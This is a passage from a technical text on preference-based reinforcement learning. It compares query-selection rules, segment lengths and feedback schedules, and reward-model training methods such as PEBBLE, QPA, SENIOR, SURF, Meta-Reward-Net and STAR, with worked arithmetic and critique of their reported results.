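Disagreement sampling, the rule used in the 2017 method, relies on an ensemble of reward models that start from different random weights. PEBBLE trains three. The rule draws a large batch of random pairs, and each model predicts the probability $P$ that the teacher will prefer the first segment. It then keeps the pairs for which $P$ has the highest variance across the models.

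Entropy sampling, PEBBLE's default, also starts from a large random batch. It keeps the pairs for which a single model's prediction has the highest entropy,

$$H(P) = -P \log P - (1-P)\log(1-P).$$

This entropy is highest at $P = 0.5$, where the model cannot predict the winner. It is unrelated to the state entropy of the exploration phase, although *SENIOR* confuses the two and describes the rule as selecting segments whose states lie far apart.

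The following pairs show how the two rules differ. The last column uses the first model's prediction.

| Predictions of the three models | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.325 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.325 |

Disagreement sampling picks the top pair, and entropy sampling picks the middle one. If the two clips in the middle pair are equally good, 0.5 is the correct prediction, and more labels will not lower its entropy. Entropy sampling can therefore keep selecting such pairs after the models have nothing left to learn from them. Disagreement sampling stops selecting them once the labels have made the models' predictions agree.

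Disagreement sampling takes more computing. A pair of 50-step segments contains 100 states with their actions, so three models need 300 evaluations per candidate pair, while a single model needs 100. The difference hardly matters for PEBBLE, because its networks are small and it trains three of them anyway to make reward learning more stable. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an ensemble may require too much computing when the reward model is as large as a language model.

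Both rules score each pair separately, so the 140 most uncertain pairs in a batch may be near-copies of each other, in which case answers to a few of them would have been enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that diversity is especially important when a system asks many queries at once.

Coverage sampling is meant to provide this diversity. It joins all the states of both segments in a pair into one long list of numbers and measures the Euclidean distance between lists. It then picks pairs one at a time to keep every candidate as close as possible to a chosen pair. Suppose four candidates lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, and two can be chosen. If the first choice is 0, the second is 10, the farthest candidate. Every candidate is then within 2 of a chosen one.

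For a robot with 58 state variables, each list has 5,800 numbers. The distances depend on the units of those variables, as in state-entropy exploration. Swapping the two clips also changes the list, even though the comparison is the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but expect it to matter little, because the same two clips are unlikely to appear in both orders.

Hybrid sampling first keeps the most uncertain pairs in the batch, measured by disagreement or entropy, and then applies coverage sampling to those pairs.

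Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose a whole batch of queries in a more principled way. They use optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing the measurements that give the best estimates of unknown quantities. Their approach has guarantees about the learned policy, and several people can answer the queries in a batch at the same time.

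### Uncertainty sampling helps mainly on harder tasks

Lee and colleagues compared uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling in PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted labels on three locomotion tasks, with ten runs each. The two uncertainty rules, disagreement and entropy, both beat uniform sampling on Quadruped but gave no gain on Walker and Cheetah. In robotic manipulation, the choice of rule made little difference on the simpler tasks of closing a drawer and opening a window, but the uncertainty rules generally did better on the others.

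The easy tasks may have left no room for improvement. If random queries are already enough to match training on the true reward, better queries cannot show a benefit. A comparison with far fewer labels would be a better test.

Lee and colleagues tested all the rules in B-Pref, but only on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries and ten runs each. Disagreement and entropy sampling did best. The rules that used coverage, including those that combined it with uncertainty, did not improve on uniform sampling and made selection slower. The problem may be the distance measure more than diversity itself, since Euclidean distance over thousands of raw state variables is a poor measure of whether two comparisons would give the reward model the same information.

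Older results are less favourable to uncertainty-based selection. Christiano and colleagues found that disagreement sampling impaired performance on some tasks compared with random queries. Still, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uncertainty-based rules often do better than random selection in experiments. They are a reasonable default on a hard task, but none of these results shows a large saving in labels across many tasks.

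### What a tie can teach

One of B-Pref's scripted teachers answers "equally good" when the true rewards of two segments are close. With this teacher and 2,000 queries on Quadruped, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules but still reached higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly uncertain queries give the reward model a lot of information despite the extra ties.

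The loss function supports this explanation for disagreement sampling. After a tie, training pushes each model's prediction towards 0.5, with a strength equal to its distance from 0.5. If three models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a tie corrects the two that were confident in opposite directions, pushing each towards 0.5 with a strength of 0.4.

The explanation works less well for entropy sampling, which selects pairs whose prediction is already close to 0.5, so a tie barely changes it. The benefit probably comes from the selected pairs that have a winner, because the label then differs from the prediction by about 0.5 whichever segment wins.

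Christiano and colleagues also found ties informative, as long as they are not too common. But Mu and colleagues found that people make more errors on close pairs, so experiments with error-free teachers may overstate how well uncertainty sampling works with people.

### How long the clips should be

On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned better from comparisons of longer segments than from comparisons of single steps. They attribute this to the context that longer segments provide. In a single frame, a raised leg could be part of a stride or the start of a fall, and only the following frames show which.

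Context cannot be the whole reason, because a scripted teacher gave the answers and needs no context to add up rewards. Comparing two 50-step segments also involves 100 states, rather than the two involved in comparing single steps, so each label constrains the reward model over a wider range of behaviour, although more loosely.

With human teachers, the time per answer matters too. Christiano and colleagues report that people compare short clips nearly as fast as single states, and that the clips are significantly more helpful. But clips can be too long. In earlier experiments by Akrour and colleagues, people compared whole trajectories. In their 2017 experiments with short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

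There is no standard segment length. For the Meta-world manipulation tasks, PEBBLE uses 10 steps, B-Pref 25 and SENIOR 50. The two segments in a query always have the same length, because otherwise the longer one could have a higher total reward just by lasting longer.

### Feedback sessions and schedules

PEBBLE collects labels in feedback sessions at fixed intervals. The number of sessions is the query budget divided by the number of queries per session. For Walker, 1,400 queries at 140 per session give ten sessions, 20,000 steps apart. In Meta-world, 2,500 queries at 64 per session give about 39 sessions, 2,400 steps apart.

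| Tasks | Budget | Queries per session | Sessions | Steps between sessions | Steps from first to last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah | 1,400 | 140 | 10 | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Quadruped | 1,400 | 70 | 20 | 20,000 | 380,000 |
| Four simpler Meta-world tasks | 2,500 | 64 | about 39 | 2,400 | about 91,000 |
| The same four tasks | 10,000 | 64 | about 156 | 2,400 | about 372,000 |
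| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 50,000 | 128 | about 391 | 4,800 | about 1,870,000 |

At 750 labels an hour, a person would need 11 minutes for a Walker session and five minutes for a session on the simpler Meta-world tasks. Shorter sessions let the reward model learn from recent answers before the next queries, but they interrupt the teacher more often. With 39 sessions, a person would have to wait for the agent 38 times.

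A smaller budget affects the labelling schedule differently in the two groups of tasks. On Walker, PEBBLE spreads 700 queries over ten sessions of 70, so labelling continues for as long as it does with 1,400. In Meta-world, the session size stays the same and labelling ends sooner, so runs with 2,500 and 10,000 labels differ in how long supervision lasts as well as in the number of labels.

Lee and colleagues used B-Pref to test whether the sessions should have equal sizes. If $t$ is the current time step and $T$ the length of an episode, the number of queries in a session follows one of three schedules:

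- uniform: the same number every time
- decreasing: roughly proportional to $T/(t+T)$
- increasing: roughly proportional to $(T+t)/T$

All three schedules used the same total number of queries. Compared with the uniform schedule, the decreasing one doubled the size of the first session and the increasing one halved it. For example, if the uniform schedule had 100 queries in the first session, the decreasing one would have 200 and the increasing one 50.

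Over ten runs per task with an error-free scripted teacher, neither alternative brought a large gain in most environments. Early labels can keep the agent from practising the wrong behaviour, while late labels concern behaviour closer to the goal. The results suggest that these benefits roughly cancel out, at least for changes of this size. Lee and colleagues proposed schedules that adapt during training, but did not test any.

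*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) analyses an adaptive approach to deciding when to request a label. Each round offers two possible actions, and the algorithm requests a label only if its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it requests a label every round. A higher threshold avoids requests about pairs for which it can already predict the preferred action. Applying this to PEBBLE would require a reliable measure of uncertainty, and agreement among three neural networks is not always reliable because they can all make the same wrong prediction.

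### Queries about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Uncertainty sampling targets gaps in the reward model anywhere in the agent's experience. Hu and colleagues argue that many of these gaps don't matter to the current policy, a problem they call query-policy misalignment. Suppose a robot has learned to stand and is now trying to walk. Comparing two early clips of it rolling on the floor might improve the reward model but would not help the robot learn to walk. The comparison's expected value of information is therefore close to zero, even if the reward models' predictions for it differ widely.

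When a method draws its queries from stored experience, many of the clips may no longer resemble the current policy's behaviour. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, PEBBLE chose its queries from the latest 100 trajectories. If only the latest ten resemble the current policy's behaviour, a random pair has a 1% chance of taking both clips from those ten. On-policy methods avoid this problem because all their clips come from the current policy.

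Hu and colleagues first compared ways of choosing clips in a small navigation task. An agent had to cross a square from $(1,1)$ to $(10,10)$, moving at most 1 in each direction per step. It received eight labels, one per session, comparing five-step clips. Uniform and disagreement sampling typically selected clips from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned faster when the queries came only from its recent behaviour.

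They found the same pattern on Walker and Cheetah. At each session they measured how likely the current policy was to produce the behaviour in the selected clips. It was low for PEBBLE and substantially higher when the queries came from recent trajectories.

### Aligning queries and replay with the current policy

Their method, QPA, changes how PEBBLE chooses queries and how its critic uses the replay buffer. It picks queries at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the latest ten, and uses a single reward model instead of an ensemble. Half of each critic training batch comes from the whole buffer and half from the recent trajectories. With 1,024 transitions in a batch and 200 equally long trajectories in the buffer, ordinary replay would take about 51 transitions from the latest ten trajectories, while this hybrid replay would take about 538. Once the labels run out, QPA returns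 to ordinary replay.

An error bound explains why the two changes belong together. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the reward model and $\alpha$ the average error of the critic in estimating returns under that learned reward. Both averages cover only the states and actions that the current policy visits. The critic's average error relative to the true reward is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

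At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $100\epsilon + \alpha$, so small reward errors can build up into large value errors. Recent queries are meant to reduce $\epsilon$, and hybrid replay is meant to reduce $\alpha$. The derivation assumes that the next state has the same distribution as the current one, which is not true in general, and Hu and colleagues offer the bound only as an intuitive explanation. The bound concerns the value of the current policy and does not show that the agent will find a better one.

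An agent that asks only about what it already does might never learn that something else is better. To test this, Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer, and performance on the locomotion tasks fell. They argue that old clips contain better behaviour only by chance, and that exploration should come from soft actor-critic's random actions. Performance also fell when they removed the algorithm's bonus for those actions. However, clips from a very small set of recent trajectories tend to look alike, which makes the queries less informative.

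The table shows the final performance of the two preference-based methods and of soft actor-critic with the true reward. Values are means over five runs, with standard deviations for the preference-based methods. Scores are returns, except for Drawer Open, where they are success rates in percent.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
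| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 65 ± 43 | 92 |

The gain is clearest on Walker, where QPA with 60 labels scored 672 and PEBBLE with 150 labels scored 571. On Quadruped and Drawer Open, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

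The table also doesn't isolate the effect of query choice, because QPA cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs for extra training data. In separate experiments on Walker and Cheetah, recent queries alone improved PEBBLE considerably. Hybrid replay was essential to the full method's success, and the shorter pairs usually helped. QPA also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah when two people gave 100 labels, although both were members of the research team.

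The results for robot arms did not carry over to another group's tests. *SENIOR* compared both methods on six Meta-world tasks, and each reached an average success rate of 53% after a million steps. QPA did much better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). The comparison is not decisive, because each figure comes from only five runs and the paper was promoting a rival method, but it does not support using recent queries as a general rule in manipulation.

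Recency can be combined with other criteria. According to *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DUO (Feng and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs that are informative, diverse and close to the current policy. An agent learning from a fixed dataset cannot collect fresh behaviour to ask about. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this case in *OPRIDE*. They attribute wasted queries to poor exploration of the dataset and to policies that exploit errors in the learned reward.

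### Clips that people can tell apart

An informative query is of little use if the teacher cannot answer it. *SENIOR* points out that uncertainty sampling may select a clip in which a robot arm hardly moves, and that such clips contribute little to learning and invite labelling errors. Its selection rule looks for two clips with clear movement in different directions:

1. Draw random pairs of segments from the replay buffer.
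2. Give each pair a motion score and keep the top 30%.
3. From these, send the teacher the pairs whose directions of movement are least alike.

The motion score depends on how tightly the positions of the robot's hand cluster within each segment. For a position $p$ in a segment $\sigma$ of $n$ steps, the estimated density is

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(p) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{p-p_i}{h}\right),$$

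where $K$ is the bell-shaped Gaussian curve and the bandwidth $h$ sets how close two positions must be to count as neighbours. The score of a pair is

$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_{p \in \sigma^0} \hat{f}_{\sigma^0}(p) + \sum_{p \in \sigma^1} \hat{f}_{\sigma^1}(p)}.$$

If the hand stays still for 50 steps, the densities in that clip add up to about $20/h$. If it moves along a line so fast that no two positions are neighbours, they add up to $0.4/h$. Two moving clips therefore score about $1.25h$, two still clips $0.025h$, and one of each $0.05h$, so a pair scores well only if both clips show movement.

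To compare the segments' directions, the rule applies principal component analysis to each segment to find the line along which its states vary most. It represents each line by a unit vector and takes the dot product $d = v^0 \cdot v^1$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. The rule selects the pairs with the lowest $d$.

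This last step is ambiguous because principal component analysis finds the line along which the hand moved but not the direction, so $v$ and $-v$ are equally valid. Two clips of the same movement can therefore score $1$ or $-1$ depending on an arbitrary choice in the software, and *SENIOR* describes no way of fixing the sign. Using the absolute value of $d$ would remove the ambiguity, but the rule would then favour perpendicular movements and could no longer recognise opposite ones.

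The rule also depends on movement being relevant to the task. Movement matters for opening a door, but if a robot should hold a cup steady, the rule would filter out its best clips. Clips can also look different but be equally good or bad. For example, two hands moving away from the handle in opposite directions are equally useless.

An ablation on six Meta-world tasks tested the selection rule without *SENIOR*'s exploration bonus. The baseline was Meta-Reward-Net, a preference-based method that used disagreement sampling. Over five runs per task, the new selection rule improved on the baseline, most visibly on locking a door. The exploration bonus mattered more for pressing a handle.

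This supports the rule as a way to find useful clips, but not the claim that it makes labelling easier, because the scripted teacher would have answered hard comparisons just as accurately as easy ones. In another experiment, the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong, and performance dropped sharply. But that error rate was fixed, so the experiment couldn't show whether the rule reduces people's mistakes. Testing this would require people to label pairs chosen by the rule and pairs chosen by uncertainty sampling, on a task where their answers can be checked against the true reward.

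## Training a reward model on few labels

After each feedback session, the reward model assigns a reward to every state and action in the replay buffer, though the teacher has seen only a few of them. One hundred comparisons of 50-step segments cover at most 10,000 steps, or 1% of a million-step run. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two failures caused by having so few labels. The reward model fits the labelled pairs but misjudges other behaviour, and the agent then overestimates the returns it can achieve.

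### Reward overfitting and value overestimation

A reward model overfits when it learns features of the labelled clips that are unrelated to the teacher's reasons. Suppose that in the first clips of a two-legged robot, the robot happens to have its left leg forward whenever it is upright. A reward for putting the left leg forward then fits the labels as well as a reward for standing upright. One of PEBBLE's reward networks has three layers of 256 units, with 131,072 weights between those layers alone, so many different reward functions can fit 100 labels.

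The cross-entropy loss adds to the problem because no finite reward gap minimizes it. Let $\Delta$ be the predicted reward of the preferred segment minus that of the other, and let $P$ be the predicted probability of the teacher's choice. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ has magnitude $1-P$, which falls from 0.047 at $\Delta = 3$ to 0.0025 at $\Delta = 6$ but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps making the model more confident about pairs it already ranks correctly, and this confidence can carry over to segments on which it has no evidence.

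Value overestimation arises in the critic. The policy is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, so it tends to choose those whose values the critic overestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 5, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 6.5 on average. The critic's training target includes the estimated value of the next action, so the overestimate spreads to earlier states.

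Errors in the reward model make this worse because small errors at each step can build up into large errors in value, as in the bound by Hu and colleagues. When the model overrates some behaviour, the agent practises it more. New labels can correct the mistake, but only until the feedback budget runs out.

### What PEBBLE does by default

As a safeguard, PEBBLE gives the agent the average output of its three reward networks, which cancels some of their individual errors. Averaging doesn't cancel the errors they share, and they may share some because all three learn from the same labels.

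PEBBLE also passes each network's output through tanh, which keeps every reward between $-1$ and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum of predicted rewards cannot exceed 100, even over an endless run. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues plotted learned rewards against true rewards and found them reasonably well aligned, although on different scales.

The tanh limit does little to prevent overfitting. Predicted rewards over a 50-step segment can sum to anything between $-50$ and 50, so the totals for two segments can differ by as much as 100. A difference of 10 already gives the higher-scoring segment a predicted probability of 0.99995 of being preferred.

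*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses two other standard machine learning safeguards when training its reward model: weight decay, which penalises large weights, and early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out comparisons no longer improves. With 100 labels, holding some back noticeably reduces the data left for training.

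### SURF: labels from the model's own predictions

The replay buffer contains millions of pairs that no teacher has judged. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trains the reward model on some of them, using the model's own predictions as labels. This technique, called pseudo-labelling, comes from image recognition. SURF also makes several training examples from each labelled pair. It replaces only the reward-learning step of PEBBLE.

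For every update of the reward model, SURF does the following:

1. It draws a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled ones.
2. It predicts which segment the teacher would prefer in each unlabelled pair, and takes the more probable answer as the pseudo-label.
3. It discards the pairs for which the probability of that answer is below a threshold $\tau$, set at 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task.
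4. It cuts a shorter piece out of every segment, labelled or not.
5. It trains the reward model on the shortened pairs with the teacher's labels and the remaining pseudo-labels.

If $\ell$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for one pair, SURF minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \ell(\sigma_l^0, \sigma_l^1, y) \; + \; \lambda \, \ell(\sigma_u^0, \sigma_u^1, \hat{y}) \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[P(\hat{y}) > \tau\big] \right].$$

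The subscripts $l$ and $u$ mark labelled and unlabelled pairs, $\hat{y}$ is the pseudo-label, and $P(\hat{y})$ is the probability the model assigns to it. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a confident prediction and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the main experiments.

At each feedback session, SURF draws the unlabelled pairs from the buffer. It draws 100 pairs for each new label if the total budget is under 1,000 labels, and ten otherwise. Walker's budget is under 1,000, so a session with ten labels adds 1,000 unlabelled pairs.

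A threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a reward gap of at least 4.60 between the two segments, and 0.999 to a gap of 6.91. Pairs of similar quality rarely pass, which is useful because a pseudo-label never marks a tie. But a pseudo-label with a probability above 0.99 updates the model with a strength below 0.01, so by itself it changes the model very little. More of the benefit probably comes from cropping. SURF computes the pseudo-label from the full segments and then trains on shorter pieces, where the prediction may be less certain. If the probability of the same answer drops to 0.9 for the shortened pair, the strength rises to 0.1.

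### Temporal cropping

In SURF, the teacher compares segments of 60 steps. Before each update, the algorithm picks a length between 45 and 55 steps and cuts a piece of that length from each segment, starting at a random point in each. A single labelled pair can produce 1,441 different shortened pairs, although they overlap heavily. QPA, the method by Hu and colleagues, creates extra labelled pairs in a similar way.

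Cropping assumes that the teacher would give the same answer for the shorter clips. This is usually reasonable for walking, where most of the clip looks alike, but riskier when a single moment decides the comparison. If a robot hand reaches a handle only in the last five steps, a crop that ends before then still has the teacher's label but doesn't show what the label was based on.

Park and colleagues tested cropping on Walker with 100 labels, letting the segment length vary by 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps in either direction. Every setting improved on PEBBLE, though 20 steps did slightly worse than 10. Multiplying the states by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping, and adding random noise to them made learning worse. Combining either with cropping did no better than cropping alone.

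### SURF's results

Park and colleagues tested SURF with an error-free scripted teacher and five runs per task. With equal numbers of labels, SURF outperformed PEBBLE on all six Meta-world manipulation tasks and matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward on four of them. It also outperformed PEBBLE on the three locomotion tasks, with 100 or 1,000 labels. When the agents saw only images, SURF with 200 labels performed about as well on Walker as an image-based algorithm trained on the true reward.

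On Window Open, where a robot arm slides a window open, SURF needed 400 labels to match soft actor-critic. Park and colleagues compare this with the 2,500 labels used in the original PEBBLE experiments and conclude that PEBBLE needs about six times as many. This ratio is uncertain because 2,500 was the smaller of the two budgets PEBBLE's developers tried on the task, and fewer labels might have been enough. The comparison at equal budgets is more reliable, and there PEBBLE remained far behind SURF with 400 labels.

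Park and colleagues tested pseudo-labels and cropping separately and together on Walker with 100 labels, Window Open with 400 and Hammer with 10,000. Each improved PEBBLE on all three tasks, and the combination did best. On Walker, they also varied the number of labels from 50 to 400 and found the largest gains at 50 and 100.

The comparison slightly favours SURF because its teacher judged 60-step clips, while PEBBLE's judged 50-step clips, so each answer covered 20% more behaviour. The threshold differs between tasks. Experimenters can choose it by checking the true return in a simulator, but with a human teacher and no true reward they would have to guess or ask for more labels.

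### How a wrong pseudo-label can persist

SURF accepts a pseudo-label when the model's confidence passes a threshold, but an overfitted model can be confident and wrong. The earlier model that rewards a forward left leg, for example, may give a probability of 0.995 to the wrong segment in an unlabelled pair, which passes a threshold of 0.99. Training on this pseudo-label raises the probability further, and similar pairs then pass the threshold too.

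A real label could stop this. If the teacher judged the same pair, the correct answer would push the model the other way with a strength of 0.995, about 200 times that of the wrong pseudo-label. SURF also predicts its pseudo-labels again at every update, so they change as soon as the model does. But the teacher may never see such a pair, because SURF picks its queries by disagreement among the three networks, and they agree if all of them have learned to reward the left leg.

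The experiments are consistent with this concern. Park and colleagues tried four thresholds on Walker, and the lowest, 0.95, performed worst. Drawing seven unlabelled pairs per labelled pair instead of four also reduced performance slightly, which they attribute to overfitting to the unlabelled data. However, both tests measured the agent's return, not how many pseudo-labels were wrong.

### Meta-Reward-Net: training the reward through the critic

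In *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), Liu, Bai and colleagues judge a reward model by how well a critic trained on its rewards predicts the teacher's answers. They do this because the agent uses the critic, rather than the reward model directly, to choose actions.

To obtain a prediction from the critic, they put its value for the first state and action of each segment into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P_Q[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{\exp Q(s^0_0, a^0_0)}{\exp Q(s^0_0, a^0_0) + \exp Q(s^1_0, a^1_0)}.$$

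The superscript marks the segment and the subscript 0 its first step. Training then has two levels. The inner level trains the critic and the policy on the current rewards, and the outer level adjusts the reward model so that the resulting critic agrees with the labels. Retraining the critic fully after every change of the reward model would take far too long, so a single update serves as an approximation:

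1. Draw a batch of transitions from the replay buffer and compute their rewards with the current reward model.
2. Make a copy of the critic and update the copy once on this batch.
3. Use the copy to predict the teacher's answers for the labelled pairs, and compute the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}$.
4. Work out how each reward in the batch affected that loss, and change the reward model to lower it.
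5. Discard the copy, recompute the rewards of the batch, and update the real critic and the policy.

The fourth step uses the chain rule. A transition $(s_t, a_t)$ contributes

$$h_t \, \nabla_\psi \hat{r}_\psi(s_t, a_t), \qquad h_t = 2\alpha \, \big(\nabla_{\hat{\theta}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}\big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s_t, a_t),$$

to the gradient, where $\psi$ are the weights of the reward model, $\theta$ those of the critic, $\hat{\theta}$ those of the updated copy and $\alpha$ the critic's learning rate. If $h_t$ is negative, a higher reward for this transition would have helped the critic to predict the labels, so the reward model raises it. If $h_t$ is positive, the model lowers it. The transitions can come from anywhere in the buffer, so a label can influence the rewards of behaviour that appears in no labelled clip.

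Meta-Reward-Net keeps the usual loss on predicted rewards alongside this one. It runs the outer-level update every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task. Liu and colleagues prove that both levels converge under standard smoothness assumptions, but this doesn't show that the learned reward is correct.

The critic's prediction is a rough substitute for a judgment of the clip. A label judges 50 recorded steps, while a Q-value covers the whole future and assumes that the agent follows its current policy after the first action. With a constant reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the first 50 steps account for 39% of the value. For example, two clips might begin with the robot in the same upright position, but in one an old policy makes it fall after 20 steps. If the current policy would not have fallen, the two starting values should be nearly equal, but fitting the label increases the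 difference between them.

Meta-Reward-Net nevertheless clearly outperformed PEBBLE and SURF in experiments, although none of the preference-based methods performed as well as soft actor-critic with the true reward. On each task, Liu and colleagues gave all methods the same small number of labels, from 100 on Walker, Cheetah, Button Press and Window Open to 10,000 on Hammer, and ran each method ten times with a scripted teacher. They repeated the test on Walker and Door Open with up to 2,000 labels, and the differences between the methods shrank as the number of labels grew.

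The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared the critics' estimates with true values on ten trajectories. On Walker, the mean squared error was 0.10 for Meta-Reward-Net and 0.12 for PEBBLE. On Door Open, it was 0.48 for Meta-Reward-Net and 0.52 for PEBBLE. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) removes the separate reward model. The value of an action minus the discounted value of the next state equals the reward for that step, so the method can derive rewards from the critic and fit them to the labels directly. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) keeps the reward model and the two levels of optimisation. Its outer level minimises the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss over segments from the policy that is optimal for the current reward, so changing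 the reward also changes the segments. Its experiments use 500 scripted labels per run.

### STAR: a limit on the reward gap

STAR deals with overfitting in the loss itself. It replaces the label $(1,0)$ with $(1-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, a change known as label smoothing. For a gap $\Delta$ in favour of the preferred segment, the loss for one pair becomes

$$L(\Delta) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} \; - \; \varepsilon \log \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}.$$

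Its derivative is the predicted probability minus the smoothed label:

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} - (1-\varepsilon).$$

The derivative is zero when the predicted probability equals $1-\varepsilon$, which means

$$\Delta = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The best gap is therefore 2.20 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.94 for STAR's default of 0.05, and 4.60 for 0.01. Without smoothing ($\varepsilon = 0$), the best gap is infinite. At a gap of 5, ordinary training widens the gap with a strength of 0.007, while training with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ narrows it with a strength of 0.043.

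This limit applies to each labelled pair on its own, and unlabelled pairs have no target. A ranking can require larger gaps. Suppose the teacher prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The three gaps can't all be 2.94, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. Training would settle at gaps of about 2.3 between A and B, 2.3 between B and C, and 4.6 between A and C.

SURF and STAR treat the reward model's confidence in opposite ways. SURF trains the model to be more certain about pairs for which its prediction is already above 0.99, while STAR is designed to keep predictions for labelled pairs at 0.95. Adding STAR's smoothing to SURF without changing the 0.99 threshold would leave SURF with fewer pseudo-labels.

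Bai and colleagues found that even $\varepsilon = 0.01$ improved performance noticeably and that very large values harmed it. The best amount of smoothing was larger for tasks with about 100 labels than for tasks with 1,000 or 4,000, which is consistent with smoothing counteracting overfitting. In plots for Cheetah and Window Open, the learned reward followed the true reward over time more closely with smoothing than without it.

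### Smoothing and wrong labels

The technique is older than STAR. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used soft labels of the form $0.9y + 0.05$, which turn 1 into 0.95 and 0 into 0.05, as STAR does with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested the same soft labels using PEBBLE on Walker, with 500 labels, five runs and a scripted teacher that gives 10% wrong answers. The gains were marginal.

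Both results can be right, as the arithmetic of the loss shows. Suppose the model correctly gives the better segment a probability of 0.95. A correct hard label widens the gap between the segments' predicted rewards with a strength of 0.05, which smoothing reduces to zero. A wrong hard label pushes in the other direction with a strength of 0.95, which smoothing reduces only to 0.90. Smoothing therefore stops the model from further widening a gap it has already learned, but does almost nothing to protect it from a wrong label, because it treats all labels alike.

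The number of labels may also matter. Walker had 500 labels, while Cheetah and Window Open had only 100, and STAR's own results suggest that smoothing helps less with more labels.

### STAR: a conservative critic

Label smoothing improves the reward model but doesn't stop the policy from favouring overrated actions. STAR therefore trains an additional critic, $Q_\xi$, using only actions the agent has tried.

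The idea is easiest to see in a task with few possible actions, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on which Bai and colleagues also tested STAR. Suppose the agent has tried two actions in some state, with estimated values of 3 and 4, and the network estimates a value of 9 for a third, untried action. An ordinary critic uses 9 as the value of that state, while the conservative critic uses 4, the higher of the values for the two tried actions.

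A simulated robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it has no list of actions tried there. STAR instead uses a soft maximum over transitions in the replay buffer:

$$\mathcal{T}^\beta Q_\xi = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(Q_\xi / \beta\right)\right].$$

For values of 1, 2 and 6, the result is 4.93 at $\beta = 1$ and 3.24 at $\beta = 10$. A small $\beta$ gives almost the maximum, 6, and a large one almost the average, 3. (The paper prints $1/\beta$ in front of the exponential, which would not have these limits.)

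The conservative critic defines a reference policy $\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)$ proportional to $\exp Q_\xi(s,a)$. The agent's policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$Q_\theta(s, \pi(s)) - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi}\big),$$

where $Q_\theta$ is the ordinary critic and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two policies differ. STAR sets $\lambda$ at 0.1. (The paper has a plus sign here, but a penalty needs a minus.) The policy can still choose new actions if the ordinary critic rates them highly enough.

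Bai and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the conservative values never exceed the ordinary optimal ones, because the maximum over some of the actions cannot be larger than the maximum over all of them. The two sets of values are equal once the agent has tried every action in every state.

However, both sets of values in this theorem use the same reward. If the reward model overrates behaviour already in the buffer, the conservative critic overrates it too. This part of STAR guards against mistakes about untried actions. Only the smoothing and new labels address mistakes about what the teacher wants.

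### STAR's results

Bai and colleagues compared four methods on three locomotion tasks and three Meta-world tasks, with a scripted teacher and five runs each. The budgets were 100 labels for Cheetah, Button Press and Window Open, 200 for Walker, 1,000 for Quadruped and 4,000 for Sweep Into. The table gives each method's score as a fraction of soft actor-critic's score with the true reward.

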